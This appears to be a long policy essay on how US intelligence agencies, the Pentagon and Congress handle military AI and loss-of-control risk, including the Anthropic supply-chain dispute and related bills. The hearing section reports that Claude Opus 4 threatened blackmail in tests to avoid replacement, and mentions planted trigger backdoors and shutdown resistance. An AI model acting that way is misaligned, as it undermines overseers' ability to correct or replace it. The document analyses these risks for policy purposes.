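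A domestic security service may find it easier to discuss autonomous AI that evades human control. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has spoken about it publicly.

### Classified work and Global Trends

In the foreword to the 2026 assessment, ODNI offered policymakers more information "in a classified setting" but did not list subjects. No classified study of AI control is publicly known. The law gives some reason to doubt that the report's annex contains one, because an annex may hold only material that would reveal sources and methods, and a judgement based on published experiments would reveal neither. A separate classified estimate could still exist, particularly if it dealt with the agencies' own tools.

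The best-known public work on the longer term is *Global Trends*, a series the National Intelligence Council published every four years, at the start of a presidential term, that looked about twenty years ahead. The 2021 edition, *Global Trends 2040*, has a short box on existential risks, meaning dangers that could damage life on a global scale. The council listed "runaway AI" among them, with engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. It described such events as unlikely but very damaging, hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for, and recommended thinking about resilience in advance.

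This assessment is thin, only a few lines in a report of more than a hundred pages, but it gives a rough likelihood and severity, which is more than the 2026 report does. It also treats runaway AI as a danger that people create, even without an adversary.

Global Trends would have been the natural place to develop the idea, because it looked beyond the coming year and already covered problems that no single country causes. But in August 2025 ODNI announced that it was closing the group that wrote the series. Gabbard's team had reviewed a draft of the 2025 edition and concluded that it broke professional standards and pushed a political agenda. Since ODNI never published the draft, outsiders cannot tell whether it contained anything new on AI.

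## The Pentagon's rules for its own AI systems

Unlike the intelligence agencies, which can only advise, the Pentagon buys AI systems, uses them in war and writes its own rules for using them. Some of those rules predate the current worry about AI by a decade. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons in November 2012. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original, writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the January 2023 revision was the first major update.

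### What the weapons directive requires

Both versions of the directive aim to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, which include strikes on the wrong target and unacceptable collateral damage. A weapon that does what its operators wanted has not failed in this sense, even if the order was foolish, so the directive mainly aims to prevent accidents.

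The Department of Defense admits that some risk will remain. The directive's glossary says that minimising failure "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets" (p. 22). The aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job. The directive gives no figure for that level, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability (p. 8). Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not require a person to approve each shot, and its glossary does not define "appropriate".

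In the first senior review, before development, the three officials look at the design and the plans, including how the weapon accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. In the second, before the forces receive the weapon, testers must have shown that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and someone must be monitoring for changes in its surroundings or data that could cause a failure (p. 16). These later requirements are sensible because they assume that some faults will appear only after the weapon is in service.

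Approval also lapses when a system's use changes substantially. If officials approved a drone to hunt patrol boats on the open ocean and the navy later wanted to use it outside a busy fishing port, the drone would need both reviews again because the surroundings are so different.

Defensive weapons that work under an operator's supervision can skip the senior review if they protect bases, ships or vehicles and fire only at objects such as incoming missiles. The exemption is reasonable because nobody has time to consult even one official, let alone three, when a missile is seconds away. But weapons of this type have killed friendly forces. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three airmen aboard. The testing rules still apply to exempt weapons.

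It is unclear how often the senior review has stopped a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons. It cited a 2019 report by the Congressional Research Service, which knew of no weapon that had gone through the review. When Human Rights Watch asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems. Perhaps no programme had needed the review, or perhaps managers designed their weapons to avoid it, which would be an effect of the rule. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

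In June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive, and the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) warned clients that the changes could radically alter the American approach to AI in war. A month later Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for a more modest update because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Defence Secretary Hegseth has announced a new command for developing autonomous weapons.

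### Agents outside the directive

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons and excludes cyber capabilities, so it does not cover a general-purpose agent that plans supply routes, writes code or searches an enemy's network, even if the agent has far more autonomy than a missile.

Software that helps choose targets may not need the senior review. The directive counts a weapon as semi-autonomous, and so exempt from the review, if it finds, tracks and ranks possible targets but leaves the choice to an operator. A separate program that only sends a list of suggestions to headquarters may not count as a weapon at all. An officer could therefore approve eighty targets proposed by an AI system within an hour, without any senior official having had to review the software.

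*A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose language model, proposed targets in the American campaign against Iran. Claude ran on classified networks through Palantir's software. A human is formally in charge, but this safeguard depends on the officer's ability to spot a bad suggestion under time pressure.

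### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

President Biden tried to address more of these issues in October 2024 with a national security memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25, and a framework that told defence and intelligence agencies how to manage the risks. The framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely for exercising constitutional rights such as free speech, or to infer a person's religion or ethnicity from biometric data alone. It also barred analysts from circulating intelligence based entirely on AI output without warning their readers. Commanders could not rely on AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless it had been rigorously tested and trained staff oversaw it.

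Agencies also could not use AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The word "informing" made this rule broader than the National Security Commission on AI's proposal, which concerned authorising a launch.

The framework set minimum practices for other "high-impact" uses, requiring agencies to assess the risks, test the system under realistic conditions, have someone independent of its developers review it, train the operators and keep monitoring the system. The high-impact list included malicious software that could rewrite its own code or spread without human direction. With such software, the risk is close to loss of control in the strict sense, and its source is an American weapon. The memorandum separately asked the government's AI Safety Institute to test companies' most capable models on a voluntary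 basis, including for the ability to carry out malicious acts autonomously.

This was a fairly serious policy by the four-step test. It named several self-inflicted risks, required agencies to assess them, gave each agency's chief AI officer a role and banned some conduct. But the chief AI officers could also waive the minimum practices.

Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. The framework existed to carry out the rescinded memorandum, so its prohibitions have probably lapsed too, except where agencies wrote them into their own policies. The nuclear rule has firmer support elsewhere, because Congress included a similar principle in the defence act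 of December 2024, as a statement of policy, and the joint statement with Xi did not depend on the memorandum.

NSPM-11 calls for systems that are robust, steerable and controllable, and it keeps responsibility for them within the chain of command. Commentators disagree about how much this language matters. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, dismissed some of the memorandum's civil liberties language as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw the memorandum and an executive order issued the same week as signs of a more cautious stance. Both have a point, since the administration wants faster adoption as well as tighter control. But much of the control it wants is over other people. For example, agencies must protect the systems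 against foreign theft and manipulation, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

Awesome Capital's *Trump signs order accelerating AI in defense* (2026) quotes a summary that directs agencies to ensure that "no entity, commercial or otherwise, can disable, degrade ..." on which American forces depend. This rule on suppliers would stop a company from switching off a targeting tool in the middle of a battle. Read broadly, it could also stop a developer from withdrawing a model after discovering that the model deceives its users, at least until the government agreed.

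### The strategy of January 2026

Five months earlier, on 9 January 2026, Hegseth had signed a six-page strategy memo ordering the armed forces to become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components, from front to back" (Department of War, 2026, p. 1). The memo set up seven lead projects. One, called Agent Network, develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, GenAI.mil, gives three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models. A third is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

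| Deadline | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 30 days | Each service, command and agency picks at least three projects to follow the lead projects; services and commands name an AI integration lead |
| 60 days | Components submit hiring plans for AI staff |
| 90 days | The department's AI office sets benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models |
| 180 days | Contracts for AI services include "any lawful use" language |
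| Six months | Users demonstrate the seven lead projects |
| Every month | Project leaders report progress |
| 30 days after a model's public release | Forces can use the new model |

None of these deadlines is for a safety test. The memo also orders the AI office to measure how fast projects deploy, how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions. An error would show up in these numbers only if it affected use or results.

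Hegseth's memo mentions an "AI arms race" almost in passing, in a paragraph about designing systems so that engineers can quickly swap their parts (p. 5). He is more direct when he writes that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that "speed wins" (p. 4). He offers no evidence about how fast China or anyone else is moving. He assumes there is a race, as the U.S.-China commission did when it called for a Manhattan Project.

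In the memo's most quoted sentence, on the same page, Hegseth writes that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". Most readers interested in AI will take "alignment" in the technical sense of making a system pursue what its developers and users intend. On that reading, Hegseth has identified a risk the department creates for itself and ordered his staff to accept it.

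He may have meant "alignment" as officials often use it, for agreement between offices. The memo uses related words that way elsewhere, as when it orders existing guidance to align with the new directives. The sentence could then mean that the department should not wait until every office agrees. The memo is ambiguous, but the technical reading seems somewhat more likely to me, or at least more natural, in a document about AI models.

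Either way, the sentence compares two risks without estimating either. The comparison may well hold for a tool that drafts routine letters, since a delay wastes staff time and a mistake is easy to correct. The comparison is much harder to defend for an agent that helps run a battle, but the memo applies it to military AI in general. A few weeks before the memo, Congress had ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, which the memo does not mention.

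Hegseth also lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate where they inhibit rapid fielding. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Some requirements surely deserve to be waived, such as a year-long security approval that duplicates another office's. But the board's power could also reach Directive 3000.09, which is a policy that the memo never names. The directive lets only the deputy secretary waive its senior review, and it is unclear from the memo whether the board could waive the directive's testing rules.

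The 30-day target for new models creates a similar conflict. The directive requires engineers who change a fielded weapon's software to retest it to make sure that critical safety features still work. A new language model can behave differently from its predecessor in unplanned ways, so each monthly update to a weapon would in principle need new tests, and the memo provides no extra testers.

### Rules and practice

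An audit published on 14 October 2026 shows how some project teams apply the rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six of the ten had identified risks in using their systems in the field. Four reported that their project's requirements did not match the department's tenets for responsible AI, which date from a 2021 memo. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

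Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Most teams had taken at least first steps towards following the tenets. The staffing figures are more worrying because they describe the whole department. In 2023, the division that teaches staff about responsible AI had permission to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, and the GAO thought it was unlikely to fill the rest.

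The department is still writing safety rules. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats AI-written code as unverified and requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record which models they used. The instruction covers one narrow kind of error, but it shows that the Pentagon can require checks while moving quickly.

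### The dispute with Anthropic

The order for "any lawful use" contracts soon led to a dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The Pentagon had begun using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy for government, according to the company's court petition as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In July 2025 they signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. That September the department insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

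Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept the department's term. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the dates from a court opinion. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk. He made the formal determination on 3 March, and on 6 March the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

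The label came from two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10, on the armed forces, covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system, and section 4713 of Title 41, on public contracts, covers the risk that "any person" will do so. Anthropic challenged the label under each law in a separate court.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the first designation on 26 March. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that she rejected the "Orwellian notion" that disagreeing with the government could make an American company a potential saboteur. She added that the Pentagon, which was still using Claude to support the bombing of Iran, could simply stop using it if it was worried.

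In mid-July the Air Force wrote to several of the largest defence contractors, telling them to remove Anthropic products from software in weapons and control systems by 1 September. Companies that ignored the letter could lose Pentagon business. About a month later the contractors learned that they did not have to remove the products immediately, though the outcome of the lawsuits could change that. ChinaTechNews' *US AI arms race* (2026), which relays reporting by The New York Times, adds that the National Security Agency was meanwhile testing Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds weaknesses in software. A former senior official compared giving it up to "unilateral disarmament".

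On 27 August Lin ruled that the designation under section 3252 was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and the company won four of its five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under section 4713 by two votes to one. Both rulings can stand because section 4713 is broader, and the appeals judges held that a supplier can count as a risk under it without a hostile motive.

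Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for the department, but civilian agencies can still use it. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities".

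### Safeguard or obstacle

The department mainly argues that it must be free to use what it buys for any lawful purpose, and that a private company should not decide how the armed forces fight. In the interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael argued that the department's suppliers are weapons developers, so a tool they cannot use for weapons is a risk to the supply chain. He also claimed that Anthropic's terms ban uses such as battlefield management, a much wider restriction than the two limits the company says it kept.

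The second argument, about reliability, is better. Anthropic trains some of its restrictions into the model, so Claude might refuse a task in the middle of an operation. The appeals court accepted that the department could reasonably fear this, and even that the company would alter Claude to block work the department considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A commander whose planning software refuses an order while missiles are in the air has a real problem. It is a problem of control in a loose sense, because the system is not doing what the people responsible for it want. But they can still switch it off and use another model, which they could not do in a true loss of control.

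Anthropic considered both uses of the government's own AI unsafe. Its limits would have protected Americans from surveillance by their own government, and soldiers and civilians from weapons that no person supervises. Lin found that the department's assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of how the technology works, which the company could have cleared up if anyone had asked. In the appeals case, Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials have also backed the company, arguing that its position strengthens the American lead in AI, Foretek (2026) reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l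 Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

The Pentagon's own rules already restrict autonomous weapons, but the department can lift that restriction by itself. It can waive or rewrite Directive 3000.09 whenever it likes, and a weapon that skipped the review could still be lawful. A limit in Anthropic's contract would hold until the department persuaded the company to lift it or changed supplier. The limit was therefore a stronger check, but also one that voters had no say in. Both facts help to explain why Hegseth would not accept it.

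OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the department's break with Anthropic. The company says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If that description is accurate, the department can accept limits of this kind. It may have objected instead to the wording of Anthropic's limits, to the restrictions inside the model or, as Lin concluded, to Anthropic's public criticism. The appeals court rejected Lin's explanation and attributed the designation to the refused contract term.

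The dispute was about what people may do with an obedient model. It did not involve tests for deception or resistance to shutdown, which the Pentagon has good reason to want because it wants its software to obey. The dispute therefore does not show that the Pentagon opposes every safeguard. But the appeals court read the law broadly, and Anthropic argues that this reading could reach any government contractor. A developer might train its model never to switch off its own monitoring, and the department could treat that restriction as a supply chain risk too if it ever wanted the monitoring off.

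## Congress between the China contest and loss of control

Congress could set firmer limits on military AI than the Pentagon sets for itself, because the Pentagon can waive its own directives but not a law. Members of both parties have expressed concern about AI defying its makers, often in the same hearings where they call for beating China.

### The hearing of June 2025

The House set up its Select Committee on China in 2023 to examine competition with the Chinese Communist Party. On 25 June 2025 the committee held a hearing titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The committee's advance notice, *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025), referred to an "AI arms race". The committee's transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), shows that four of the 14 members who asked questions, two Democrats and two Republicans, raised the possibility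 that an AI system might act against the people running it.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix*, a film in which humans fight machines they no longer control. He said that nobody should release an AGI, American or Chinese, until people know it is safe. He also said, without giving evidence, that China was "making an all-out push to dominate AGI". Kyle Chan, the Brookings specialist who disputes this, testified when the committee returned to the subject in 2026.

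Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, presented the most concrete evidence. Anthropic had asked Claude Opus 4, then its most advanced model, to act as an assistant at a fictional company and had given it access to emails implying that the company would soon replace the model and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some runs, Claude tried to avoid being replaced by threatening to reveal the affair. Clark said that models from every major AI company behaved similarly in tests, but that nobody had yet seen this in real use.

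He then used the example as a reason to worry about China: "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China." Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should worry that his own computer might turn on him. Clark said no, because American companies study such behaviour and publish what they find, increasingly with help from the government's AI testing office. He said Americans would not find out if a Chinese model behaved that way.

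Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said that developers can plant hidden behaviour that a trigger word sets off, and that checking a single outside model for it would take one of his teams a month. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied. His doubt was reasonable, because publishing a fault doesn't fix it, and the accidents of summer 2026 came from American companies that publish a great deal.

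Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, thought that safety and speed were in conflict. Clark disagreed, comparing AI to cars, which people buy partly because they have seat belts and airbags. The comparison works for faults that customers can see, but a buyer cannot easily tell whether a model would resist being shut down. Clark was less sure later in the hearing. When Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked about mandatory outside checks on high-risk systems, Clark spoke of the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible". He thought it was too early for mandatory checks and wanted agreed tests first, ideally within a year.

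Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, told Johnson that too much attention to safety would "absolutely" slow the country down. He suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risks, but the July 2024 party document that Matt Sheehan noticed suggests otherwise. Mahnken's better argument was that Chinese commanders might trust AI's battle plans too much and start a war they could not win. Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, answered that Americans also had to be realistic about what to expect from AI.

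Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI systems that do their own research and write their own rules. Clark said nobody would want a system to design its successor if it occasionally tries blackmail. Mark Beall, the third witness, said the red line was an AGI-level system that can build its own successors, whoever owns it. Moran agreed, then said the United States had to win the race.

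Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked the most direct question about American systems. She asked whether a loss of control by any state, "including our own", could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Her time had run out, so she requested written answers, but the transcript has only a heading where they should be.

Few members seem to have left the hearing with that question in mind. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, had said that he worried much less about Americans following norms for AI than about China. At the committee's follow-up hearing, André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, recalled that the earlier session had shown the high stakes of competition with China.

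### Mark Beall's two races

Beall had worked at the Pentagon, where he helped launch the Joint AI Center. He had also co-founded Gladstone AI, which later published Harris and Harris's plan for a superintelligence project. By 2025 he worked for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group.

He told the committee that the United States was in two races. One is a traditional rivalry with China, pursued with new tools, for commercial, military and political advantage. The other is the race towards superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time" because people may lose control of such systems. He urged Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risks of loss of control and of weaponisation. If uncontrollable systems seemed close, he wanted a "narrow dialogue" with China about safeguards.

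A month earlier he had been much blunter with an audience of AI researchers and engineers. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall (2025) said that AGI matters more than competition with China and that the AGI race "cannot be won with China—only survived". He wanted a "grand bargain" with Beijing, funding for alignment research on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and shutdown mechanisms that even a superhuman system could not override. He was willing to consider nationalising AGI development if it threatened the constitutional order.

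He left the grand bargain and nationalisation out of his testimony to the committee and presented his programme as a way to secure American dominance. This was probably good tactics, since a committee on China is more likely to fund tests that help the country win. But it also let members see him as one more witness in favour of racing.

The distinction between the two races is useful but hard to maintain, because the same companies compete in both, using the same chips and often the same models. Beall himself called for deregulation, faster military adoption and more data centres abroad, all of which would give developers more money and computing power to build superintelligence. He also told the committee to "shatter bureaucratic barriers" that keep AI from soldiers. Hegseth's strategy memo made a similar call seven months later and listed testing among the possible barriers.

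Beall had a good argument for people who care only about winning. He thought a nuclear accident had led to regulation so heavy that the United States lost much of its nuclear industry, and that a few sensible federal rules now could prevent the same overreaction to an AI accident.

### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

In December 2025, Congress acted on advanced AI in the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defence policy. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported the plan for the committee when House and Senate negotiators published their compromise text. The committee requirement became law on 18 December as section 1535.

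The law gave the secretary of defence until 1 April 2026 to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, co-chair it. The other members include the deputy heads of the armed services, four under secretaries and the chief digital and AI officer. Unlike the members of an advisory commission, these officials can change what the department does.

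The full text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), gives the committee six duties. It must assess where adversaries' AI is heading, including any pursuit of AGI, and prepare defences against that AI. It must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI. The other three duties concern the Pentagon itself. The committee must write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist today, study how such systems would affect commanders, and write a strategy for adopting and overseeing them.

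That strategy must include an assessment of whether humans can override AI "through technical, policy, or other operational controls". This is the right test for an agent that resists shutdown, and neither the U.S.-China commission's AGI proposal nor Hegseth's memo included it. However, the guardrails have to preserve appropriate human decisions only "to the extent practical". The drafters defined "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI, so the committee has to decide for itself when a system is close enough to AGI to count.

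The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part of its report. The committee ends on 31 December 2027.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June that the Pentagon had set up the committee, though the department does not have to announce this. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and it may meet only three or four times before the report is due. Basumallik and colleagues worry that busy members will send subordinates, who could write a report that satisfies Congress without addressing the hard disagreements. In March Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a briefing on the committee within 60 days and suggested topics related to competition with China.

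The 2027 act could still change the committee. House and Senate negotiators were working on the final text in November 2026, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Basumallik and colleagues describe changes in the two chambers' drafts on autonomous weapons, AI purchasing, the large-scale use of agents and the reporting of AI incidents inside the department, but mention none to the committee's duties or deadlines. Incident reporting would help the committee because the department would have to keep a record of its own failures.

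### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, three months after Beall had asked for a classified testing programme. Their bill would create a similar programme at the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced models would have to take part before deploying them, and those who broke the rules would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would also give Congress options for overseeing superintelligence, including nationalisation.

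The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario so broadly that a faulty summary could count as one. That would be a serious flaw in a ban, but it does less harm in a testing programme, because testers can record minor deviations and report the dangerous ones separately. The definition also covers the most important case, systems that subvert oversight or shutdown. However, the department would have to separate the dangerous cases from the minor ones itself, and a single figure for "loss of control" would mean very little.

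Congress has not passed the bill. If it does not pass before a new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and the senators will have to introduce it again.

It would bind companies but would not directly limit how the armed forces use a model after testing. Blumenthal has noticed this gap. In September 2026 he said that a runaway AI could harm the Pentagon like any other organisation, and that the department was good at assessing risks but had so far avoided this one, according to *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, an article in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava that draws on Politico. The air force secretary, Troy Meink, had just called AI a race that the United States must not lose.

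### The House report on Chinese models

In April 2026 the Select Committee on China and the Homeland Security Committee began a joint investigation into Chinese AI models. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax among the developers. The committees questioned American companies that might use the models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They published their report on 20 November, with five findings:

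1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of this use is hard to track.
2. Companies choose them because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance.
3. Much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models, and American firms help to supply the training data.
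4. China gives the weights away deliberately, with state backing, to make other countries dependent, and it has begun to charge for some uses.
5. The risks grow as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss differences in how they behave.

The chairmen compare the models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. American carriers kept buying it after a 2012 warning from Congress, and the government later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. AI models would be harder to remove, because anyone can download one, modify it and build it into another product under a new name.

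The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) groups its recommendations under five headings: building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing threat information and strengthening defences, punishing illicit extraction, and setting lasting rules with allies. None of the headings refers to faults in American systems, though an inventory of running models could include American ones. The report mentions American open-weight strategy, but the issue there is whether American companies have a cheap and capable alternative to Chinese models.

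An investigation into Chinese models can reasonably leave other matters out, but two of the findings have consequences for American AI that the headings do not reflect. If ordinary tests can miss dangerous behaviour in a Chinese model, they can also miss it in an American one, because the weakness is in the tests. Clark's month-long search for hidden triggers would be just as necessary for an American model.

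The finding on extraction also weakens the case for racing. The chairmen's foreword cites a September report that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release only five months before. The House Homeland Security Committee rightly treats this as evidence that China is catching up. It also suggests that when an American company builds a dangerous capability, others may soon have it without the safeguards.

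### Ansari, Sanders and the midterms

Some members want to stop the race. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the bill would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology.

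In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat in the House, responded that Congress's "top priority" must be to rein in the leading AI companies, pause advanced development and ban superintelligence, and that this could not wait until 2027. Sanders said that if leading scientists feared AI becoming independent of human control, the country should do everything in its power to prevent that.

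The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, had already rejected a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Sanders's bill would restrain only American developers, but he had also called on Trump and Xi to negotiate an international pause. Such a pause would answer much of Stanley's objection if China agreed and inspectors could verify compliance.

Sanders addressed his demands to "the new Democratic majority" elected in the midterms on 3 November. New members take their seats in January. A majority chooses committee chairs, decides which bills come to a vote and can call officials to testify, so Tokuda's question could get its own hearing. Passing a law is much harder, because the president can veto a bill and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump says that AI will remain under human control, and his administration prefers working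 with AI companies to regulating them, as it did in the voluntary accord described in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

The annual defence act is the most likely way around this, because presidents rarely want to veto it. Unlike most AI bills, it also covers the Pentagon's own systems.

### What the laws require

Speeches and unpassed bills only show that some members recognise a risk. The 2026 defence act shows what Congress could agree on. The main provisions on AI risk, as described by Basumallik and colleagues and in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), divide roughly like this:

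| Section | What it requires | Main source of danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1532 | The Pentagon may not use DeepSeek or other AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with case-by-case waivers | Foreign AI |
| 6601 | The National Security Agency writes guidance against theft and sabotage of AI | Foreign states |
| 1512 | The Pentagon adopts one security policy for its AI, covering poisoned data, jailbreaks and unauthorised access | Attackers |
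| 1061 | The Pentagon tells Congress within 30 days when it waives its autonomous weapons directive | Its own weapons |
| 1533 | A Pentagon team sets standards for AI models by June 2027 and assesses major systems by January 2028 | Its own models |
| 1535 | The steering committee reports on advanced AI by 31 January 2027 | Both |

Congress has therefore named the risk from the Pentagon's own AI, although section 1535 refers to overriding systems and does not mention losing control. It has also ordered assessments, which is more than the intelligence agencies have published. But the assessments will be late. Clark wanted agreed tests by the middle of 2026, and the Pentagon's standards are due a year after that. Section 1533 counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and it excludes systems still in research. An agent that plans strikes for a staff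 of forty could therefore fall outside the assessment requirement.

The laws assign duties but provide little money, and the steering committee has no budget of its own. The Pentagon's office for responsible AI, the subject of Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), is an example of how little an office with assigned duties can do without enough staff.

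Congress treats the two kinds of risk most differently when it sets binding limits. The ban on DeepSeek restricts what the Pentagon itself may use, but it responds to a foreign threat. Nothing comparable stops the department from using an American model that fails a test. The rule on waivers only requires the department to tell Congress about a weapon that has skipped the review. Earlier defence acts added briefings on any change to the directive and, until 2029, yearly reports on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves. These should at least show members whether the review ever stops a weapon. The Senate's draft for 2027 would go further by writing detailed rules for autonomous weapons into law, so the department could no longer change them on its own.

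Congress could also take the simpler step of holding back part of the budget for AI agents until the steering committee's report arrives. Section 1509 of the same act does something similar, limiting the money for a project to link the armed forces' command networks until the Pentagon explains how it will guide the spending and measure progress.

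## The 2026 accidents and the Super Intelligence Force

Congress passed the 2026 defence act before American AI had caused a serious public accident. By the following autumn it had caused several, none of them planned by an enemy. If officials had written little about the risks of their own AI only because it had not yet caused serious accidents, they should have written more after these.

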